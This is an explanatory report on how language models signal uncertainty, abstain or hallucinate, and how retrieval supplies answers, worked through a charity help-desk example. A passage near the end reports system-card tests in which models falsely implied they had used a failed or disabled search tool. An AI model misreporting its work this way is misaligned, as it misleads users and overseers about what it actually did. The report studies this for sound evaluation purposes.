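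Older models were badly overconfident. *ConfRAG* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that when Llama-3.1-70B's stated confidence was 80% on a set of factual questions called CRAG, it was right only 33% of the time. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 more recent models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, some of which nobody could answer without having been at a particular place. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Guessing among four options with a stated confidence of 25% scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a person with internet access and one minute per question, while five of the 15 models scored worse than guessing.

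Some later models are still overconfident. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering agents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a confidence of 90% or more for almost every answer. In one condition, those answers averaged 98.5% stated confidence, and 83% of them were right. Across models from six laboratories, 72% of the wrong answers came with a confidence of at least 80%, so withholding every answer below 80% would have removed little more than a quarter of the errors.

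How well a model's stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones depends heavily on the questions. On 99 questions from TriviaQA, a fairly easy set, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.96 for a DeepSeek model and 0.94 for a Claude Sonnet model. The DeepSeek model got only about nine questions wrong, so its figure is imprecise. On the harder SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro sets, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.68 for models that don't write out their reasoning. It also found that stated confidence was a better guide to whether a model would stick with an answer or abstain than to whether the answer was right.

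### The probabilities of the words

A model's token probabilities can also help show when it does not know an answer. If it gives "masonry" a probability of 0.95 as the next word, only 0.05 is left for alternatives, whereas a deposit of "£15" at 0.3 leaves 0.7. In the same tests on SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro, the probability of the answer had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, better than stated confidence. *The First Token Knows* (2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of two sets. A confidence measure based on the first token of the answer did best in five of the six combinations of model and question set, ahead of methods that needed ten extra answers. Stated confidence averaged 0.70.

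Many commercial services don't reveal these probabilities. The probabilities are also harder to interpret when a model writes out its reasoning before answering, because once the reasoning has arrived at "£15", the model will repeat "£15" with high probability whether or not the reasoning was sound.

A related method, P(True), measures confidence as the probability the model gives to the word "True" when shown its own answer and asked whether it is true. On the 99 TriviaQA questions, it did slightly better than stated confidence for Sonnet and slightly worse for DeepSeek.

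Developers with full access to a model can combine signals from its output with its hidden states, the internal activity that passes between layers, but the gain may be small. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding hidden states raised AUROC on multiple-choice questions by 0.03 for a Qwen model and 0.06 for a Llama model. On a task about whether identifiers existed in a database, where the output signals were already close to perfect, the gain was under 0.005.

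### Agreement among repeated answers

When a model has no information about a fact, it often invents a different answer each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday. Repeating the question can therefore expose a guess. But simply comparing the words would treat "£15" and "fifteen pounds" as a disagreement. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, avoids this by comparing meanings. *HalluScan* (2026) sets out the steps:

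1. Sample K answers to the same question.
2. Use a language model to check which answers imply each other, and group two answers together if each implies the other.
3. Divide the number of answers in each group by K to get the group's share, p.
4. Compute the entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, summing over the groups.

Suppose the charity asks its closed-book assistant for the ladder deposit ten times. Five answers amount to £15, three to £20 and two to £25. The shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so

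H = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03

For ten answers, H reaches its maximum of ln 10, or 2.30, when all ten differ in meaning. If the question is which drill bit suits brick, and nine answers recommend a masonry bit while one recommends something else, H is only 0.33. With a threshold of 0.7, the software would show the answer about drill bits and withhold the one about the deposit. The threshold has to come from trials on questions with known answers, and each user's question now requires generating ten answers and comparing them.

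Semantic entropy works well on some tasks and poorly on others. Using five samples per question, Brzezinka found that it separated right from wrong answers about famous athletes with an AUROC of up to 0.87, while statistics of the model's internal activity were of little use on the same task. But in Nguyen and colleagues' tests of whether a question was answerable, it averaged 0.53, close to chance. One possible reason is that a model may give the same unsupported answer every time.

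No signal is best in every setting. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared three signals on 50 difficult science questions for gpt-4.1-mini. Agreement correlated most strongly with correctness, at 0.31, but stated confidence was better for choosing which questions to answer. These differences were within the margin of error, and no signal was reliable enough to determine by itself when the model should abstain. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) adds that whether stated confidence or token probability ranks higher can depend on how researchers measure them, even for the same answers.

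### Errors that look like knowledge

All of these signals assume that a model shows some uncertainty when it answers wrongly, but a false association can be as strong as a true one. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. This association leads the model to answer "Chicago", which is right if the question is where Obama studied but wrong if it is where he was born.

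To test this, they gave LLaMA-3-8B 12,293 factual sentences to complete. For each wrong completion, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. A large change meant that the error depended on associations with the subject, as in the Obama example. A small change meant that the model had made little use of the subject and produced a generic guess. The best classifier of hidden states separated generic guesses from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but its AUROC was only 0.69 for errors based on associations. For token probability, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.49.

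Cheang and colleagues conclude that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. This partly follows from how they sorted the errors. They classed an error as an association if the answer depended strongly on the subject of the question, which is also typical of correct recall. However, separate interventions on other parts of the model showed the same pattern. By their figures, associations accounted for about 1% of the errors on the least-read Wikipedia subjects and 29% on the most-read, so internal states are a weaker signal of error on the popular subjects that users are likely to ask about.

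Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, called an error consistent if 15 randomly sampled answers all had the same meaning as the model's original wrong answer. They tested how well four kinds of signal separated errors from correct answers, using four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two question sets.

| Signal | AUROC, errors that vary | AUROC, consistent errors |
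|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Classifier trained on hidden states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy cannot detect consistent errors, because ten identical answers have an entropy of zero whether they are right or wrong. The decline in the other signals is more informative, because the definition did not guarantee it. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, larger ones made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many consistent errors, or slightly more.

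A second model can help detect errors that the first makes consistently. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. Adding a classifier based on a second model's hidden states raised the AUROC for detecting consistent errors to between 0.81 and 0.93. This method wouldn't catch a misconception that both models had learned from similar training text.

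### How post-training changes the signal

Post-training may not preserve the rough calibration that comes from pretraining, and a high probability may then partly reflect the style that raters prefer. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite research in which training on human feedback distorted models' probabilities, and a study in which training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Reasoning itself doesn't necessarily harm calibration. In the team's own tests, GPT-5 had better Brier scores at standard and high reasoning effort (0.117 and 0.121) than at low effort (0.141).

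Post-training can also strengthen the signal. Kazei tested how much a model's hidden states improve predictions of whether its answer is correct, compared with predictions from the question's text alone. For Qwen3-1.7B, they added at most about 3 percentage points of accuracy on the 784 questions. For Llama 3.2 3B, on two other question sets, they added 21 to 25 points. Kazei notes that Llama 3's developers included a stage that identified questions the model answered confidently but wrongly, and trained it to refuse them. Gemma 2's developers also used examples that encouraged refusals, according to Ferrando and colleagues, but Kazei found no equivalent of Llama's stage in the Gemma or Qwen reports. Choosing examples from the model's own confident errors may explain Llama's larger gain, though Kazei had no version of Llama without that stage to compare.

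## Instructing a model to admit ignorance

Instructing a model to admit ignorance can lower the guess rate, g, but it gives the model no new facts, so the gap share, u, stays the same. In tests so far, such instructions have usually reduced guessing, but often not by enough.

### Forms of instruction

The mildest form of the instruction gives the model permission to admit ignorance. Anthropic's developer guide to reducing hallucinations recommends explicitly allowing Claude to say "I don't know". One sample prompt asks for an assessment of a company takeover based on a report, and supplies a sentence to use if the model is unsure or the report lacks the information: "I don't have enough information to confidently assess this." Permission can matter because a question normally implies that the user expects an answer. In 2026, it was enough to stop DeepSeek's default model from inventing Kalai's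 birthday.

A stricter instruction, used in AA-Omniscience, tells the model to answer only if it is confident. But "confident" has no fixed meaning, so one model might answer when it is 60% sure and another only at 95%. In 2025, DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong birthdays even though the prompt asked for a date only if it knew one.

Stating the penalty for a wrong answer gives the model a numerical threshold for abstaining instead of a vague word. Kalai and colleagues suggest telling the model that "correct answers receive 1 and incorrect answers receive −1", and that it should therefore abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be correct.

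Developers can also put worked examples in the prompt, pairing some questions with answers and others with an admission of ignorance. An early OpenAI sample prompt for GPT-3 included the question "How many squigs are in a bonk?" with the answer "Unknown". That question is easy to recognise as nonsense, whereas one about the charity's late fees looks sensible. The charity would probably do better with an example that resembles the questions its assistant can't answer.

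For the charity's closed-book assistant, the four forms might read as follows.

| Form | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Permission | "If you don't know, you can say so." |
| Condition | "Answer only if you are confident. No answer is better than a wrong one." |
| Stated penalty | "A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and 'I don't know' scores 0." |
| Worked examples | A question about drill bits with its answer, then one about late fees with "I don't know; please ask the staff." |

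Another approach is to ask the model for an answer and a confidence level, and have the software show the answer only if the confidence is above a threshold. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) prompted the model for its best guess and its confidence as a percentage. The charity could change the threshold without rewriting the prompt, but overconfident wrong answers would still be shown.

### How a penalty sets a threshold

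Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If the model's best answer has a probability p of being right, answering earns an average of

p − (1 − p)L

This is above 0 when p(1 + L) > L. The model should therefore answer only when p is above the correctness threshold,

t = L/(1 + L)

| Penalty for a wrong answer (L) | Threshold (t) | When answering scores better than abstaining |
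|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Whenever there is any chance of being right |
| 1 | 1/2 = 0.50 | Above 50% |
| 3 | 3/4 = 0.75 | Above 75% |
| 9 | 9/10 = 0.90 | Above 90% |

For example, if the assistant's guess of a £15 deposit has a 60% chance of being right, answering earns an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point. When the penalty is 3 points, answering loses an average of 0.6 points, so the assistant should abstain.

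The same threshold results from giving 1 point for a right answer, t points for an abstention and none for a wrong answer. Answering then earns p points on average, and abstaining earns t. Kalai and colleagues used this version in their main experiment because they thought it was easier to understand. A small trial with penalties instead of rewards gave similar results.

The right penalty depends on how much harm a wrong answer could do. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up acronym with a false capacity limit for a lift, which is far more dangerous. A wrong opening time would waste a member's trip to the charity, but a wrong maximum load for a ladder could injure someone. A single penalty can't capture every difference, since overstating the load is worse than understating it. Developers' general policies don't set the penalty either. OpenAI's Model Spec of December 2025, which describes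 how the company's models should behave, ranked a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but didn't specify by how much.

### Testing a stated penalty

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether models act on a stated scoring rule. They put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using default settings. The prompt contained only the question in one condition, and also stated a scoring rule in the others, with thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. They averaged the scores of two answers per question in each condition. GPT-4.1 graded the answers using SimpleQA's standard instructions.

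With a penalty of 1, the net score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. The researchers also applied this penalty to answers from the question-only condition, so comparing the two conditions isolates the effect of telling the model about the penalty.

| Model | Net score, question only | Net score, penalty of 1 stated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | +0.03 |
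| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | +0.13 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | +0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | +0.07 |

All four models improved, but by very different amounts. Without the rule, Gemini answered 71% of the questions correctly. Its net score of 0.43 implies that it got about 28% wrong and abstained on about 1%. Stating the penalty barely improved its net score. Grok also answered nearly every question without the rule, but it gained 0.20, so a low abstention rate alone doesn't show how a model will respond to the instruction.

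At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero even though the prompt stated the rule. A model that always abstained would have scored higher. A score below zero means that a model gave fewer than L right answers for each wrong one, so the share of its attempted answers that were right was below t. At a penalty of 3, that share was below 75% for every model. If the models had attempted only questions on which they really had more than a 75% chance of being right, the share would have been above 75%.

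The models abstained more as the threshold rose in all cases but one, so they did not simply ignore the rule. They may have overestimated their chances of being right, or failed to apply the threshold to a reasonable estimate. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but models often state high confidence in wrong answers, so overestimation is probably a large part of the problem.

SimpleQA is also a hard test, because Wei and colleagues built it from questions that earlier OpenAI models tended to get wrong. A typical help desk should receive fewer questions of this kind. The scores can't predict how often the charity's assistant would be wrong, but they do show that an assistant whose prompt says to answer only when 90% sure may be wrong much more than 10% of the time.

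### Comparing two answers

Kalai and colleagues also combined the stated rule with their consistency check, in which a model judges whether two of its own answers are consistent. If they are, the software returns the first one; otherwise, it abstains. The check doesn't require the prompt to mention abstaining, so its effect can be compared with the effect of the stated penalty. These are the net scores with a penalty of 1.

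| Model | Question only | Penalty stated | Check only | Penalty stated and check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

For Gemini and GPT-5, the check alone helped much more than the stated penalty alone. For Grok and Claude, the two helped about equally. Using both was best for every model, but the gain was usually smaller than the two separate gains added together. GPT-5 gained 0.13 from the penalty and 0.23 from the check, but only 0.25 from both, probably because each often led it to withhold the same wrong answers.

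The models evidently had information about their errors that they didn't use when they answered only once. The check needs at least three calls to the model instead of one, and it can't catch an error the model makes both times. The published scores imply that about a third of the wrong answers from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok passed the check, as did about two-thirds of Claude's. Claude had already abstained on about a third of the questions without being asked to, so a larger share of its remaining errors may have been ones it makes consistently.

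With a penalty of 0, abstaining is pointless, so the researchers had each model pick the better of its two answers instead. This slightly raised the accuracy of all four models compared with giving the same instruction and taking one answer.

### Telling a model to guess

Instructions can also increase hallucination. Kalai and colleagues tested two smaller OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, on SimpleQA. They first gave the models only the question, then added a statement that only fully correct answers would receive credit, so the model should make its best guess.

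| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Given only the question, GPT-5-mini was less accurate than o4-mini. When both had to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, so its lower accuracy had come from abstaining. Guessing gave it about 6 more right answers and about 56 more wrong ones per 100 questions, which means most of its abstentions had avoided wrong answers.

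One added instruction, to guess, raised GPT-5-mini's wrong answers from 25% to 98% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, which is roughly the change in g. For o4-mini, the same share rose only from 97% to 99%. A developer could easily undo GPT-5-mini's caution by accident. For example, a system prompt telling the charity's assistant always to give members a definite answer might have much the same effect as telling it to guess.

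Getting a model to abstain when unsure isn't necessarily as easy as getting it to guess. Instead of answering every question, the model must judge its own knowledge to decide which ones to leave unanswered.

### One instruction for every model

AA-Omniscience shows how much models differ when they all receive the same instruction to admit ignorance. Jackson and colleagues give the models no documents, search or other tools, and prompt each one to answer only if it is confident. Because the wording is constant, differences in how often models guess mainly reflect the models and their settings.

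The test's hallucination rate (wrong answers divided by questions not answered correctly) is close but not identical to g under an admission instruction. Some wrong answers concern facts that the model had learned but failed to recall properly, which belong under e. The questions counted also differ between models, because a model that answers more questions correctly is left with a smaller and probably harder set.

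The test began in November 2025 with 6,000 questions. Jackson and colleagues reported that only three of the 36 models tested at the time gave more right answers than wrong ones. GPT-5 at high effort and Grok 4 both answered 39% of the questions correctly, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% correctly but had a lower hallucination rate, 26%.

The current version, v1.1, has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it leaves out questions that had become too easy and corrects some ambiguous ones, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those from the old version. Hallucination rates still vary widely between models. Artificial Analysis reports a rate of about 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, and in November 2026 it reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Both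 models were instructed to answer only if confident.

Training can also change the rate sharply between releases. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, with no loss of accuracy.

A small model can have a low rate. LFM3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters, has one of the lowest rates on the current version, at 8%. OpenAI suggests that recognising its limits may be easier for a small model. For example, a model that can't answer any questions in Māori can decline them all, but one that can answer some has to assess each question separately.

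#### Working out wrong answers from the net score

The model with the highest net score, Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort, has an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. Its share of wrong answers follows from the formula that Jackson and colleagues give:

net score = 100 × (correct − wrong) / all questions

The descriptions of v1.1 are consistent with this formula. Artificial Analysis says that scores run from −100 to 100 and that a score of 0 means equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. That is possible only if a wrong answer subtracts as many points as a right answer adds. Abstentions are still neutral.

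Fable 5.2, the model with the most correct answers in this test, was therefore wrong on about 79 − 67 = 12% of all questions. Because both figures are rounded, the true share could be from 11% to 13%. The remaining 9% or so were abstentions and partly correct answers. Of the 21% that it didn't answer correctly, it guessed wrong on about 12/21, or 57%, even though the prompt told it to answer only if confident.

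Whether that makes it a good choice depends on the penalty for wrong answers. Suppose another model answered only 50% of the questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of 4%, so that it was wrong on 2% of all questions.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.2 | Hypothetical cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79 − 12 = 67 | 50 − 2 = 48 |
| 3 | 79 − 36 = 43 | 50 − 6 = 44 |
| 9 | 79 − 108 = −29 | 50 − 18 = 32 |

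Fable 5.2 is much better at a penalty of 1, the two are about equal at 3, and the cautious model is much better at 9. This comparison assumes that each model gives the same answers whatever the penalty, but Fable 5.2 might abstain more and score better if the prompt stated a penalty of 9.

The net score can also overrate a model that abstains too much. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model abstaining on every question in the original test would have scored 0 and ranked fourth out of 36.

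### What the model and the wording each determine

AA-Omniscience tested many models with one instruction, while the SimpleQA tests tried different instructions on each model. Together, the results suggest that a model's training largely determines how well it separates questions it can answer from those it can't, and how often it abstains by default. The wording of the instruction changes how much evidence the model seems to require before it answers, but this effect is much larger in some models than in others.

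The kind of instruction appears to matter more than its exact phrasing. Telling GPT-5-mini to guess changed its behaviour completely, whereas stating the same scoring rule as a penalty or as a reward for abstaining made little difference in a small trial by Kalai and colleagues. The trial compared only those two versions of one rule, so other rewordings could still matter. Caution is also warranted because, in one case, a model failed to abstain more at a higher threshold.

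An instruction that works with one model may therefore have little effect on another, including a newer model from the same company. The charity would need to repeat its tests whenever it changed the model or the prompt. It could ask about invented tools and rules to measure g, and about ordinary tools to check whether the assistant had begun declining questions it could answer.

### The cost in needless refusals

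A needless refusal is an abstention on a question the model would have answered correctly. Suppose an instruction halves the charity's g, which removes 12 of its 27 wrong answers, but also makes the assistant abstain on 5 of the 53 questions it had answered correctly. With a penalty of L for each wrong answer, the score changes by 12L − 5, so the instruction is worth using if L is above 5/12 (about 0.4).

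More generally, extra caution improves the score when the penalty for a wrong answer is greater than the number of right answers lost divided by the number of wrong answers avoided. The results of Kalai and colleagues can be used to calculate this ratio for the consistency check, and for GPT-5-mini's usual caution compared with guessing.

| Source of caution | Right answers lost per 100 questions | Wrong answers avoided per 100 questions | Ratio |
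|---|---|---|---|
| Check, Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 19 | 0.5 |
| Check, GPT-5 | 7 | 30 | 0.2 |
| Check, Grok 4 | 13 | 32 | 0.4 |
| Check, Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 10 | 0.3 |
| Usual caution, GPT-5-mini | 6 | 56 | 0.1 |

All the ratios are below 1, so in each case the caution was worthwhile for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does at least as much harm as a right answer does good. The losses are still substantial, with Grok losing more than a quarter of its right answers to the check.

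Claude Opus 4.5 withheld some correct answers by default. Its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the prompt stated that errors carried no penalty. If it then answered nearly every question, about a quarter of its answers to questions it had previously declined were right and the rest were wrong. Declining those questions would be a mistake in a quiz with no penalty for errors, but reasonable for a help desk.

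These ratios come from difficult questions, on which models make many errors. Models make fewer errors on easier questions, so the same caution could prevent more correct answers than wrong ones. When Nguyen and colleagues strengthened the components that favour abstention in small models, false abstentions rose by as many percentage points as false answers fell. An instruction that makes a model more reluctant to answer questions in general could have a similar effect.

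### Questions that nobody can answer

Some questions have no answer, and others don't contain enough information to be answered. If a member asks the charity "How much is the deposit?" without naming a tool, the assistant should ask which tool the member means, even if it could give the deposit for every tool.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including questions with unknown answers, false premises or missing details, subjective questions, and questions that rely on outdated information. Larger models were not much better at abstaining than smaller ones. A carefully written system prompt increased abstention, but the researchers concluded that it didn't fix the models' inability to reason about uncertainty.

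They also found that training models to reason reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. Yet OpenAI had found that its reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview declined to answer SimpleQA questions more often than GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. OpenAI suggested that reasoning might help a model recognise that it doesn't know the answer.

The two results may not conflict. SimpleQA asks for obscure facts that do have answers, and reasoning gives a model a chance to notice that it can't recall one. When a mathematics problem lacks a necessary number, a model trained on solvable problems may assume a value. The results also come from different models with different training, so they don't establish a general effect of reasoning. A model's score on unanswerable questions may also be a poor guide to how often it invents the charity's late fees, because those fees do exist.

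### Training that rewards abstention

Unlike a prompt, training can repeatedly compare the model's answers with the truth and adjust the model accordingly. A penalty stated in a prompt relies on the model's existing confidence. Training with a similar penalty can also change which questions the model declines to answer.

*TruthRL* (2025) uses the scoring rule with L = 1 as a training signal instead of an instruction. It trains the model by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. A correct answer receives a reward of 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. This training reduced hallucinations by 28.9% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, in tests with and without retrieved documents.

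Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, use a different reward, the binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR). During training, software retrieves documents and checks the model's response against them. The response earns 1 if the check finds it entirely correct and 0 otherwise, so finding one false claim in a long answer reduces the reward to 0. The documents are used only for grading, and the trained model can answer without retrieving any.

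The researchers trained Qwen3 reasoning models in this way. The models learned to say "I don't know" to some short factual questions. They gave 44.4% fewer wrong answers on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works of varying fame, and 21.7% fewer on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. They did no worse at mathematics, programming and following instructions. Rewarding partial correctness also made the models more factual, but it reduced the quality of their responses.

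A drop in wrong answers doesn't by itself show that a model has become better at judging what it knows, because abstaining at random would also reduce them. The number of right answers lost matters as much here as it does when a model is instructed to admit ignorance.

Training and instructions can be combined. For example, Huang and colleagues fine-tune a model to admit uncertainty and also tell it to answer only if confident. Training sets a general level of caution for every organisation that uses the model, while a prompt can state a different penalty for wrong answers in a quiz than in a safety guide. Kalai and colleagues therefore want developers to test whether models adjust how often they abstain across a range of stated penalties.

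Even if the assistant correctly declined every question about the charity's rules, members would still have to ask someone else how much the deposit on the ladder is.

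## How retrieval supplies the answer, and how much it helps

The assistant can get the deposit amount for a ladder from a search of the charity's price list. Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced the name retrieval-augmented generation in 2020, in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their system searched Wikipedia, and they trained its text generator to use the retrieved passages. Many developers now skip this training and put the retrieved text in the prompt of a general-purpose model. Wang, Ma and Kumar (2025) describe this as the mainstream approach in *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*.

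### One question, stage by stage

Suppose a member asks, "How much is the deposit on a ladder?" A typical system would handle the question in the following stages. The first two run before anyone asks a question, and again whenever the charity changes a document.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | The handbook, price list and safety leaflets | 200 short passages, each labelled with its source |
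| Indexing | The 200 passages | A record of which passages contain each word, and a vector (a list of numbers) for each passage |
| Keyword search | The question and the word record | The 20 passages with the best word matches |
| Search by meaning | The question and the vectors | The 20 passages closest in meaning |
| Reranking | The question and up to 40 passages | The best 5, in order |
| Building the prompt | Instructions, the 5 passages and the question | A single text |
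| Writing the answer | The prompt | "The deposit is £20", with a passage number |
| Attaching the citation | The answer and the passage number | The answer with a link to the price list |

Splitting documents keeps the prompt short, but it can separate a fact from its context. If the cut falls between the heading "Ladders" and the line "Deposit: £20", the second passage doesn't show which tool the deposit is for. Developers reduce this risk by overlapping neighbouring passages or repeating the heading in each one. Wang and colleagues instead indexed whole Wikipedia pages, because splitting had caused a noticeable share of the errors in their pilot studies.

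### Matching words

BM25 is a standard formula for keyword search. It favours passages that contain the question's words, especially words that few other passages contain. In a common version, a passage's score is the sum, over the words in the question, of

IDF × f(k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁(1 − b + bL))

- f is the number of times the word appears in the passage.
- L is the length of the passage divided by the average length.
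- IDF (inverse document frequency) measures how rare the word is. It equals ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5)), where N is the number of passages and n is the number that contain the word.
- k₁ and b are settings. A lower k₁ makes repeated words count for less, and a higher b penalises long passages more. Wang and colleagues used 0.9 and 0.8.

If 9 of the charity's 200 passages contain "ladder" and 19 contain "deposit", the IDF is 3.05 for "ladder" and 2.33 for "deposit". A word such as "the", which appears in every passage, has an IDF of almost zero, so it hardly affects the ranking.

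The passage from the price list mentions "ladder" twice and "deposit" once. If it is of average length, L is 1 and the formula gives

3.05 × (2 × 1.9)/2.9 + 2.33 × (1 × 1.9)/1.9 = 4.00 + 2.33 = 6.33

A safety leaflet of the same length that mentions "ladder" four times but never "deposit" scores only 4.73. Repeating "ladder" more often wouldn't put it ahead, because the word can contribute at most 3.05 × 1.9, or 5.80.

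Keyword search fails when the question and the document use different words. A member might ask, "What do I pay up front to borrow some steps?" None of the important words in that question appear in a price list that says "Ladders: £20 refundable deposit".

### Matching meanings

An embedding model converts a text into a vector. Its developers train it on pairs of related texts, such as questions and their answers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of this is cosine similarity, which for two vectors a and b is

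cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The numerator multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the results, and the denominator multiplies their lengths. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

Real vectors contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough for an illustration. Suppose the question about steps has the vector (2, 1, 2), the price list (2, 2, 1) and the safety leaflet (2, −2, 1). All three vectors have a length of 3.

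- Price list: (2×2 + 1×2 + 2×1)/9 = 8/9 = 0.89
- Safety leaflet: (2×2 − 1×2 + 2×1)/9 = 4/9 = 0.44

The price list therefore ranks higher, even though it shares no important word with the question. Embeddings are less reliable for exact names and codes. Two drills whose model numbers differ by one digit may have nearly identical vectors, but a keyword search can distinguish them, so many systems run both kinds of search.

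### Reranking, answering and citing

An embedding model processes the question and each passage separately, so it can't compare their details. A reranker is a model that processes the two together and gives the pair a relevance score. It could, for example, give a low score to a passage about the deposit on a ladder rack when the question is about ladders. Running it on every passage in a large collection would be slow, so the software runs it only on those the earlier searches found.

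The software then combines the best passages, the question and instructions into a prompt. In Wang and colleagues' prompt, each page has a number, a title and its text. The model must explain its reasoning in under 200 words, give the number of the page that contains the answer, and then state the answer. The prompt also includes an admission instruction, which gives the model a fixed sentence to use if no page contains the answer. When asked which organ a pacemaker is associated with, the model cited page 35, on pacemaker syndrome, and answered "Heart". Wang and colleagues used no separate reranker, and they note that asking for the page number makes the language model rerank the pages implicitly.

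The software attaches the citation simply by replacing the page number with a link. A member can follow the link to check the answer, but the page may not support the answer, because the model generates the page number the same way as the rest of its text.

### Letting the model run the search

In the system described so far, the software searches once for every question, using the member's own words. Many current systems instead give the model a search tool, and the software searches only when the model generates a query. The software adds the results to the text, and the model then generates either another query or an answer.

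Searching more than once helps with questions that need several steps. One question in the search part of the FACTS benchmark asks for the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*. A model can first search for the creator, then for that person's films. Cheng and colleagues gave all 15 models the same search engine, and the models averaged 3.2 to 4.7 searches per question. More searching didn't mean better answers. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, 84%, with 3.4 searches per question, while Grok 4 Fast searched the most and scored 67%.

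Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, raised the maximum number of search rounds for o4-mini from 0 to 19. Its accuracy on answerable questions improved greatly with the first search, peaked at about seven and then levelled off, while the cost kept rising. Across nine models, search roughly doubled the average cost per correct response, counting both text processed and searches.

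A model that controls its own searches also has to detect when a search is needed. If it is confident in the wrong deposit amount, it may answer without searching the price list. The charity could avoid this by making the software search every time, though some of those searches would be unnecessary.

The search tool can also fail, and an assistant can then appear to have consulted the charity's documents when it has not. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes tests in which researchers disabled the browsing tool or made it return errors. OpenAI classed 61% of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 11% for gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a similar test, in which GPT-5.6 Sol failed to acknowledge the missing tool ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

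### Recall at k

Recall at k is the share of questions for which the right document is among the first k results. Wang and colleagues measured it for BM25 on three sets of questions with answers in Wikipedia. One set, Natural Questions, consists of queries that people typed into Google.

| Pages retrieved (k) | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.8% | 24.9% | 16.2% |
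| 10 | 55.7% | 52.6% | 47.9% |
| 100 | 82.0% | 72.3% | 72.2% |
| 1,000 | 93.6% | 86.1% | 87.3% |

These figures come from keyword search over millions of whole pages. Adding a search by meaning or a reranker could improve them, and the charity's 200 passages should be much easier to search.

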